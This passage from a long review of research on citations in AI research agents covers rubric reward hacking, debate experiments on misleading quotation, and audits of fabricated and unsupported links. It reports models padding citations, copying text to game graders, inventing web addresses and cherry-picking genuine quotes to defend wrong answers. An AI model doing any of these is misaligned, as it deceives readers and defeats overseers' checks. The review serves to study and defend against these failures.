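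A score that combines precision and recall can hide padding. On a separate set of real security policies, the model that had learned to pad its citations had the highest combined score of any version tested, because citing nearly everything gave it a recall of 0.965. Its precision, 0.702, tied for the lowest. Anyone training an agent to quote would need to track precision separately.

### Weak and strong graders

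Graders of open-ended answers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (the larger GPT-OSS-120B). The rubrics covered answer quality in general, not quotes.

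A panel of three stronger models checked the judges' work. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

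With the weak judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The strong judge was much better, but a substantial share of the credit it gave was still undeserved. The panel could be wrong too, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 33%, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. In 21%, the answer matched only the topic. These errors matter most for quotes, because a judge that makes the first will pass a partly supported claim, and one that makes the second will pass a genuine quote about something else. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, but less often.

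The rubrics themselves were a second problem, which better judging did not solve. After training with the strong medical judge, a panel of models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

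Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria for correctness or for avoiding something carried 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the link between this weighting and excess in answers is a correlation, which they did not test by changing the weights. Still, "every claim has a quote" also rewards an answer for containing something, so adding it to such a rubric would not discourage excess.

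Requiring quotes can also make a grader stricter. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a model trained on rubric scores increasingly asserted that its answers met the criteria, even when the requested explanation was missing, and the judge could give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the answers with a judge instructed to ignore bare assertions and quote the text that satisfied each criterion. They also removed credit if the quoted text was missing, was only a heading or only restated the request. The new instructions lowered the scores, and checking the quoted text lowered them only slightly further.

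### How research agents earn points for citations

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, give an unusually full account of how to train an open research agent. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches, reads and writes long reports. It attaches its citations to snippets, short pieces of retrieved text, so a grader can compare each claim with specific evidence. The snippets are not quotes in the report, but the reward for citing them is close to what a reward for quotes would look like:

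citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited snippet labels that exist

claim score = 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

An LLM judge scores support as 1 (full), 0.5 (partial) or 0 (none), and relevance as 1 or 0. A claim without a citation scores 0 if the judge decides it needs one and 1 if it doesn't. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) adapts this reward for another research agent.

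This reward penalises both invented snippet labels and missing citations, so it is much better than counting sources. But it gives partly supported claims a generous two-thirds of full credit (2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67).

In the clinical benchmark described earlier, Claude Opus 5's quotes fully supported 37.1% of its claims and partly supported another 60.6%. If every snippet label existed, results like these would earn a citation reward of about 0.87 out of 1. GPT-5 mini, with 78.3% of its claims fully supported, would earn about 0.95, so more than doubling the share of fully supported claims would add only about 0.08 to the reward.

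The formula has three further weaknesses:

- **Surplus snippets.** The judge reads all the snippets for a claim together, so an irrelevant one beside a relevant one may cost nothing.
- **Filler.** A sentence that needs no citation scores 1, so adding such sentences can raise the average.
- **Copying.** A claim copied from a snippet is fully supported by it, even if it does little to answer the question.

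The first two follow from the formula and do not show that DR Tulu exploited them. Shao and colleagues give copying retrieved text to raise citation precision as an example of reward hacking. They counter this by updating the rubric during training. Another model compares several of the agent's answers and writes new criteria that penalise any bad habits it finds. Anyone who sets a quote requirement should expect the same copying, because an agent can easily satisfy the requirement by stringing together copied sentences.

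The citation reward was a small part of DR Tulu's training. The main run used it for the first 650 steps. Continuing one run with and without it gave comparable benchmark results, and Shao and colleagues attribute the agent's improvement to the rubrics. The comparison suggests that a citation reward adds little when the agent is already rewarded for well-supported reports in other ways, but it does not measure the effect of a quote requirement.

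*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) makes the citation reward harder to game by adding it only if the agent's final answer is correct. This works for training questions with a known answer, but most research reports have no single answer to check.

*Proof-of-Use* (2025) addresses citations that play no part in the agent's reasoning. During training, software alters the cited evidence, measures how much the model's judgement of that evidence's usefulness changes, and rewards the model for being sensitive to the alteration. This could discourage models from adding citations after reaching an answer, which quote checks and support checks often miss.

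### What a reward on quotes would have to penalise

The simplest reward would give one point for each genuine quote. The experiments and formulas above suggest how a model could exploit this reward, and each correction creates a new way to exploit it.

| What the model could do | Reward that would allow it | What the grader must penalise |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a quote | Counts quotes without checking them | Quotes that fail the quote check |
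| Attach a genuine but irrelevant sentence | Checks only that the words exist | Quotes that do not support the claim |
| Support one point out of two | Gives generous partial credit | Every unsupported point |
| Add surplus quotes or quote a whole page | Asks only whether the evidence is sufficient | Quoted text that the claim does not need |
| Leave difficult claims without quotes | Scores only the claims that have quotes | Factual claims without evidence |
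| Add easy claims or copy passages | Averages the score over all claims | Material that does not help answer the question |
| Quote words out of context | Shows the judge only the quote | Quotes whose meaning the surrounding text changes |
| Leave out contrary evidence | Shows the judge only the chosen sources | Important omissions |

The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose an accepted quote earns 1 point and a rejected one costs *p* points. If the grader will accept a doubtful quote with probability *q*, attaching it gains *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) points on average. This is positive whenever

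q > p ÷ (1 + p)

With no penalty, attaching the quote always raises the model's expected reward. With a penalty of 2, it does so only if *q* is above two-thirds. But *q* is the chance that the grader accepts the quote, not the chance that the quote is good. If a weak grader accepts 75% of inadequate quotes, the penalty has to exceed 3 points before attaching one lowers the expected reward. A penalty that large would also make the model drop many good quotes that the grader might wrongly reject.

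Padding needs its own penalty, and *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes one. Its grader divides an answer into small units and calculates the share that are both necessary and correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of that share and the share of rubric criteria met, so a high score on one cannot fully make up for a low score on the other. A strict version for quotes could discourage useful corroboration, because a second independent source would count as unnecessary if the first already supports the claim. The grader would have to distinguish independent confirmation from repetition.

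A model also needs a way to decline to answer, and that is easy to get wrong. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent that earned 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and a fixed 0.05 for declining. When they started reinforcement learning without first training the agent on examples, it declined 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly, because declining was much easier than searching.

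Basing the reward for declining on how likely the agent was to answer each question correctly worked better. In an agent that had first learned from examples, this raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%. A reward on quotes would need a similar balance, or the agent might learn to make no claims that need evidence.

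The hardest behaviour to reward is reporting contrary evidence. A grader could compare the report with every page the agent fetched and penalise important omissions, but the agent might then learn to avoid pages likely to contain contrary evidence. The grader would therefore need evidence from a search that the agent doesn't control. DR Tulu's training already does part of this. Before training begins, software searches for each question and a model writes the initial rubric from the results. A developer could have that model include the strongest evidence against the likely answer in the rubric.

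## Experiments in which true quotes are used to mislead

The models in the benchmarks were trying to answer correctly, so their quotes fell short mainly by omitting information. To study quote mining, researchers need a model that is arguing for something false, which experiments on AI debate provide. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers developed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

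In the experiments most relevant to quotes, debaters argue about a text that the judge cannot read, and one of them has to defend the wrong answer. Software checks every quote against the text and tells the judge which ones are genuine, so inventing a quote helps a debater little. The better strategy is to quote real passages that seem to support the wrong answer and leave out the rest.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assign the model the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The model's quotes go through the same check as a debater's, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of having an opponent.

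### Debates about hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens, from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The team kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time, but fewer than half of those with 45 seconds, had answered correctly. Judges chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

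Each debate had three rounds. Each debater could write up to 150 words a round and a consultant up to 300, so judges saw about the same amount of text in both conditions. The quote check required an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The debaters and consultants were GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, and software picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each turn.

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
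|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

With a single consultant, the model judge did little better than guessing, even though it could tell which quotes were genuine. A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%.

Human judges made 161 wrong decisions out of 953, erring in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Khan and colleagues read all 161 transcripts to find the causes, and sometimes identified several for one error. In 74% of the wrong consultancy decisions, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted passages that made their answer plausible and avoided those that would have disproved it, even when the judge asked. In only 14% of the errors did the judge agree with the consultant without having seen any plausible evidence.

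The errors in debates had a different main cause. In 67% of them, the debater arguing for the right answer chose its quotes badly, often leaving out a passage from the story that would have settled the question. In 26%, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with any quote.

Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters and consultants could show a model judge. The judge's accuracy was lowest when they could only argue, because those defending the wrong answer could make things up. Adding verified quotes raised accuracy. It was highest when the judge saw only quotes, which suggests that the prose around a genuine quote is responsible for much of the misleading effect. This supports using answers made only of extracts, although the test used one model and one set of stories.

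Model judges sometimes gave weight to quotes marked as unverified, even though they were told to trust only verified ones. Some readers will therefore probably believe a quote that failed verification even if it is shown with a warning, so removing the quote is safer.

### One sentence, two answers

Two earlier studies by another team seem to contradict these results. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about QuALITY texts. Each argument came with one to three passages from the text. The writers earned a bonus when a judge chose their answer, so those assigned a wrong answer had a reason to pick misleading passages.

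One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had trapped some travellers. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to the ship's masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship's machine pleads with a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters will be displeased. The writer with the wrong answer added that the masters were probably bounty hunters. A quote check would pass that line for either answer.

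The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages each writer had chosen, and some saw the passages and the arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the passages but no arguments.

The second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of rebuttals, each with its own quotes. In the alien ship example, the rebuttal to the wrong answer quoted the machine as saying, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." But another writer attacked the right answer by quoting a description of the travellers as caught "like rabbits in a snare" to suggest that bounty hunters had set a trap. The rebuttals did not help. Judges who saw only quotes were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and declined to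 answer the rest. Those who also saw arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

Neither study tested whether opposition is useless, although the titles of both papers suggest that it is. Judges in the comparison groups already saw passages from both sides, so the studies measured what arguments add to opposing quotes. The arguments added nothing, which fits the finding by Khan and colleagues that quotes alone worked best. Judges in the first study could also click on a passage to see it in the story, which gave them some protection against words taken out of context.

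### Other texts and other judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, using only language models as judges. Three tasks had a hidden text and a quote check. The others, such as mathematics and general knowledge, had no source to quote.

On the three tasks where the text was hidden from the judge, debate again led to more accurate decisions than consultancy. Debate also beat no help for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the text worked better than any form of debate or consultancy. Likewise, readers of a research report are better off opening the source than weighing quotes that someone else picked from it.

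The results were weaker than in the earlier study. More persuasive debaters improved the judge's accuracy only slightly and less consistently. When judges could read the text, or the task had none, debate gave them little or no advantage over answering by themselves. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the quote check, more than the arguing, produced the high accuracy that Khan's team reported. They add that such a check may be unrealistic for supervising superhuman AI, because the evidence may not be searchable text. That objection matters less for research agents, since most of what they cite is searchable text.

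They also found that when the instructions used the word "quote", models tended to copy only what characters said in a story, and often copied nothing from articles without characters. Asking for a "passage" avoided this.

### Why an opponent matters

A quote check leaves a model free to choose which genuine evidence to show. Someone defending a false claim can show a few genuine quotes in its favour and nothing against it, and an honest person defending a true claim may do the same. Khan and colleagues point out that a judge who sees no contrary evidence cannot tell whether there is none or whether the consultant is hiding it.

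A little probability makes the point more exact. When a judge sees a convincing genuine quote, the odds that the claim is true should change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(convincing quote | true claim) ÷ P(convincing quote | false claim)

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a skilled persuader can find a convincing quote for 95% of true claims and 60% of false ones. A judge who sees such a quote should put the probability that the claim is true at only 61%. These numbers are invented, but the rate for false claims need not be low, because a long text usually contains something that can be made to fit.

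Suppose there is also an opponent who can find a damaging genuine quote against 70% of false claims and 10% of true ones, regardless of what the persuader found. If the opponent finds one, the probability that the claim is true falls to 18%. If the opponent looks and finds nothing, it rises to 83%. The opponent's silence is evidence for the claim because the opponent was able to object and had a reason to.

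The benefit depends on how well the opponent searches. If it could find damaging quotes against only 20% of false claims, its silence would raise the probability from 61% to just 64%. Similarly, the main cause of error in the story debates was that the debater with the right answer missed the passage that would have won.

### A research agent has no opponent

Like a consultant in these experiments, a research agent chooses which quotes to show, and no opponent responds. But consultants are assigned the wrong answer half the time, while a research agent picks its own conclusion, which is often right.

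Kenton and colleagues also tested "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. On the tasks with a hidden text, the consultant chose the right answer 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate overall than when the same model faced an opponent. However, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. When the model faced an opponent, they were much better at noticing a wrong answer and somewhat worse at accepting a right one.

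An invented example shows the trade-off. If an agent is right 88% of the time, a reader who accepts every answer will also be right 88% of the time. Suppose that with an opponent present, the reader accepts 85% of the agent's right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. The reader is then right 82% of the time (0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.60). The reader is less accurate overall but now catches 60% of the agent's errors instead of none. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

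Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured the harm that a lone adviser can do to people. They asked participants whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after a conversation with one or two GPT-4o advisers. The advisers cited sources for their arguments, but no software checked quotes, so this is evidence about citations. The published counts for the single adviser give these results:

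| The adviser argued for | Sessions | Participants right before | Participants right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct position | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The incorrect position | 230 | 61% | 37% |

A single adviser moved people about equally in whichever direction it argued, so its citations evidently did little to help them tell good advice from bad. With two opposing advisers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%.

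A larger experiment with a newer model supports the same conclusion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known technologies, with no hidden text and no quote check. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single consultant left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

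Several differences make it hard to predict how much a lone research agent would mislead its readers. Readers can usually open the agent's sources, which the judges in the story debates could not do, so they may find it easier to catch misleading quotes. But those judges knew that the consultant might be defending a wrong answer, and readers of a polished report may be less wary. The evidence is also spread over many web pages, so contrary passages are harder to find than in one story. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would carry over to debates that quote the scientific literature.

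Training could make the problem worse. When Khan and colleagues selected consultants' arguments for persuasiveness, the judge's accuracy fell because the selection helped wrong consultants more than right ones. The same kind of selection raised accuracy with debaters. A developer who trains a single agent on readers' approval might therefore get an agent that is better at choosing quotes that make its answer look right, even if every quote passes the verbatim check.

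### Adding an opponent

A developer could have a second model challenge a research agent's finished report. The second model would receive the claims and the pages the agent fetched, run its own searches, and quote the strongest evidence against each main claim. Its quotes would go through the same check as the agent's.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a single critique can provide nearly all of the benefit of a debate. The study tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge solutions to programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judge. In three of five pairs of models, a critic improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

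In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge largely stopped checking for itself once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it spots errors better than the judge does and the judge treats its criticisms as claims to verify. This conclusion is a hypothesis, since it rests on only five pairs, and the tasks involved no quotes. Still, it suggests a way to test an opponent before relying on it.

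A critic can also mislead the judge, particularly if its developer trains it to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The judge favoured long criticisms, so without a length limit the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer fixed this. The model's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained without a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for longer. A critic of research reports might similarly learn to quote every minor reservation in a paper, making sound claims look doubtful.

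### Detecting quotes taken out of context

A developer could have software look for signs of misleading selection instead of using an opponent. For a single source, the software would compare the quote with the text around it.

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) examined answers that ranged from direct quotation to free rewording of their sources. When an answer consisted of quotes, the paper found that a citation failed to support it only when the quote had been taken out of context. In one example, a system answered a question about Indian property law with the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right". The cited page did contain those words, but as one of the statements that students had to mark as correct or incorrect in a multiple-choice question.

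Journalists had the same problem before research agents existed. *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning* (Song et al., 2023) studies headlines that use a speaker's words in a way that changes their meaning. The method trains embeddings so that quotes with the same meaning are close together. If the quote in a headline is not close to any quote in the article, the headline has probably distorted it.

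Software could apply the same idea to fragments that a research agent quotes, comparing each one with the full sentence or paragraph it came from and flagging large differences in meaning. That might catch "ending fines emptied the shelves" in the library example. However, similarity scores can change very little when a single "not" is removed, so a model that compares the two passages would probably be more reliable.

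### Detecting one-sided evidence

Cherry-picking across several sources is harder to detect. Even when software supplies the evidence on both sides, a judge model may still pick one.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested judge models on claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset in which people labelled each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. A panel of three models voting together judged 18.7% of 150 conflicting claims to be simply supported or refuted. Four newer models judging individually did so for 21.3% to 48.0% of the claims. The instructions described the "conflicting" verdict in detail, gave three examples and told the judges not to reduce such cases to one side.

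One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear tight-fitting N95 masks for long periods. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. A research report could likewise quote the refutation accurately without telling readers about the exception.

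Xu asked the judges in a new conversation whether the evidence was materially two-sided. Two of them gave usable results. They recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases where they had earlier picked a side despite conflicting evidence, and reported a conflict in under 12% of the cases where picking a side had been correct. A separate question about contrary evidence may therefore catch many cases that a single request for a verdict misses.

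All the remedies Xu tested (voting, confidence thresholds and breaking the task into steps) left a substantial number of errors, and breaking the task into steps also made judges call some one-sided evidence conflicting. The judges were about as likely to pick a side when the evidence was insufficient as when it was conflicting, so they seem to have a general tendency to give a verdict when they should withhold one. The exact rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has independently confirmed how reliable its "conflicting" label is.

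Evidence that someone else selects could also mislead a judge. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that selected true statements can shift what model agents believe.

Systems that must find the evidence themselves still do worse. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) gave fact-checking agents instructions based on the guidelines of the news agency AFP, including how to compare independent sources and resolve conflicts between them. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 70.8% to 74.8%. The average F1 score, which weights all four verdicts equally, rose from 43.9% to 50.2%. The gap between accuracy and F1 means that the agent did much worse on some verdicts than on others. The weaker ones are probably "conflicting" and "not enough evidence", since most AVeriTeC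 claims are supported or refuted. Most of the improvement came from using the guidelines during the search, before the agent had any evidence to judge.

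## Audits of citations in research agents' reports

Most research agents cite web pages or papers by link and are not required to quote them. Audits of their reports therefore show the problem that a verbatim quote requirement is supposed to solve. Unless noted otherwise, the rates below are for citations, not quotes.

Auditors mostly measure citation recall, the share of claims supported by their citations, and citation precision, the share of citations that support the claim beside them. Indiscriminate citing raises recall but lowers precision, according to *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023).

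### Links that never existed

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* estimates that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses are fabricated. Software requested each address and, if the page did not load, looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If there was an archived copy, the address counted as a dead link, because the page must once have existed. Otherwise, it counted as fabricated. The table shows five of the ten systems tested.

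| System | Links | Did not load | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

Together, the two research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. But nearly three-quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight search models. Google's agent cited 113 links per report, which works out to about 15 invented links in each, compared with one or two for OpenAI's agent.

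All the failed links from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models with search were invented. A system that takes its links from real search results should occasionally cite a page that has since disappeared. None of these models did, which suggests that they were writing some addresses from memory.

The study reports covering about 221,000 links, but its invented-link rates are based on far fewer. About 168,000 of the links came from three newer models answering experts' questions, and the overall rate for those, 8.2%, counts all links that did not load, whether or not they were invented. The paper reports 53,090 links from the ten systems, but its counts for those systems add up to 23,269. The larger number may cover all 23 systems in the dataset.

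The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, but the archive test can also overcount invented addresses, because it treats a real page's address as invented if the page disappears before the archive saves it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same kind of test and describes addresses that fail it as likely inventions.

In an earlier study, published in 2025, Wu and colleagues used their system SourceCheckup to check references in medical answers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that models without web access in that study gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with retrieval avoided inventing them. The later study covered a wider range of subjects and found invented links in all ten systems. Many links for health questions also failed to load, including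 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

Broken links were easy to remove. The researchers gave three models a tool that ran the archive test, and let them correct their links before finishing. On 435 questions, the share of links that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and to under 1% for the other two models. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds.

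The experiment did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims. A model that replaces a broken link with a working one may still leave the claim unsupported, as may a model that replaces a rejected quote with a genuine one.

### Working links to pages that do not support the claim

Onweller and colleagues measured what a link check leaves out. They ran 14 models as research agents, each with web search and instructions to cite sources, and then processed the reports in four steps:

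1. An ordinary program, with no language model, parses the report and finds citations in several formats, such as numbered references and inline links.
2. The program splits the text into sentences and pairs each one with its citations. A citation at the end of a passage also counts for the uncited sentences before it.
3. Software downloads every cited page.
4. Three checks give each pair a pass or a fail. Software tests whether the link works, and an LLM judge decides whether the page is on the same topic and whether it supports the facts in the sentence.

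A sentence fails the fact check if the page contradicts it, does not mention the fact or leaves the matter uncertain.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
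| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Each of the eleven commercial models nearly always cited working pages, and usually relevant ones. But depending on the model, 23% to 61% of citations led to a page that did not support the facts in the sentence. Readers who only glance at the page could easily miss this.

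GPT-5 mini had the lowest fact-check score of the commercial models, although it had the highest rate of full support in the clinical quotation benchmark. In that benchmark it received a few relevant sections and had to quote them, while in this audit it had to search the web and could cite a whole page. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the difference in its results to the quote requirement. They show that a model's ability to support claims from a short text poorly predicts how well it will do as a research agent.

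The fact check is probably too strict in places. It scores each citation separately, so if two sources each support half of a sentence, both can fail. It also requires a citation to support earlier sentences that it may not have been meant to cover, which penalises models that put one citation after a long passage. For the relevance check, the judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. The paper does not say whether the same limit applied to the fact check. If it did, facts further down a page would have counted as missing.

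Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts, but did not publish how often it agreed with people. They describe a set of 130 questions, but the sample may have been smaller. Several of the published success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30. The large gap between the best and worst models is more reliable than the ranking of the models in the middle.

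### More searching, weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two of the models could make for each report. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
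| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% at every depth. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models were overloaded and confused facts from different sources. A simpler explanation is that an agent with more material writes more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper also doesn't give the number of claims behind each percentage, so the sharp drop for GPT-5.4 between 100 and 150 calls may be partly due to chance.

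How well a quote requirement works depends on why the citation fails to support the claim. If an agent attaches a fact to the wrong page, it will not find the fact there to quote, and the requirement could expose the mistake. But an agent that adds detail found in no source can still attach a genuine quote that supports the rest of the sentence.

### Where errors enter a report

Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back through the open-source research agents AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. All three have a searcher that condenses web pages, researchers that write notes, and an orchestrator that produces the final report. In MS-Agent, a separate reporter writes the first draft.

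The method tests one sentence at a time against the input of the component that wrote it. An LLM judge copies out every passage in that input that supports the sentence. Hirsch and colleagues impose a verbatim quote requirement on the judge itself: software rejects any passage that is not an exact copy, and a further test asks whether the passages together support the sentence. If either test fails, the judge tries again with feedback. The sentence then gets one of five verdicts:

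- **Hallucination.** The input does not fully support the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input.** The support comes from material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output.** The input had citations, but the component dropped them all.
- **Insufficient citations.** The component kept some citations but lost one that the sentence needs.
- **No mistake.** The sentence is supported and correctly cited.

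If a faulty sentence in the final report gets the verdict "no mistake", the error must have come from an earlier step. The software traces the copied passages to the component that wrote them and repeats the test there, until it finds the error or reaches a web page.

Human annotators gave the same verdict as the method for 76% of 50 sentences, so the results are approximate.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
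|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall of the final report | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors that began with the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | About 31% | About 11% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q's reports were missing or incomplete citations for information the orchestrator had in its input, rather than inventions. MS-Agent sometimes cited the reference codes of its own internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which ran entirely on a small open model, often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Its reports were still competitive with MS-Agent's on a standard measure of report quality, so that measure is evidently a poor way to detect bad citations.

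A quote requirement would force an orchestrator to keep a passage from the source beside each claim, which could prevent many of the citation faults. It would be less effective against invented statistics, because the agent could attach a genuine sentence that doesn't contain the number.

### A fabricated claim with three real citations

One of AI-Q's errors arose before any of its own models had generated any text. The report discussed plans to track objects in cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon.

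1. **Searcher.** A commercial search service, Tavily, returned text from web pages together with a summary it had written. According to the summary, a new US Space Force office would share tracking data with NASA and allied countries and feed it into joint databases. None of the retrieved pages contained these commitments.
2. **Researcher.** The researcher restated the claim about databases in its note and attached links to two real articles, which the searcher had supplied.
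3. **Orchestrator.** The final report mentioned "plans to integrate tracking data into shared SSA databases" (SSA stands for space situational awareness) and cited three real articles.

The researcher and the orchestrator both accurately reported what they had received. The articles existed and were about the right subject, so neither a link check nor a relevance check was likely to flag a problem.

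A quote check could have exposed the claim at the first step if every sentence of Tavily's summary had been required to quote a retrieved page. But AI-Q's developers do not control how Tavily writes its summaries, so the researcher is the first component where they could impose the rule. The check would have to search only the page text, because the researcher's input also included Tavily's summary, and a check that searched the whole input would have found the fabricated words there and passed them. A check on the orchestrator would fail in the same way if it searched the researcher's notes.

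Even a check against the right text might not have removed the claim. The researcher could have kept the mention of the databases and quoted a genuine sentence about the creation of the office, which would have passed the check while supporting only part of the claim.

Hirsch and colleagues describe two other chains in AI-Q. In one, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling Google's cloud servers, including commands that do not appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator kept the citation but restated the procedure more vaguely, which made the invention harder to spot. In the other, a researcher took figures on pension funds' investments from several documents but cited only an OECD report that did not support them. A quote check would catch the miscited figures only if it searched the cited report alone, not everything the researcher had collected.

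### Giving the writer copied text

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researchers' notes with snippets copied from the pages they cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
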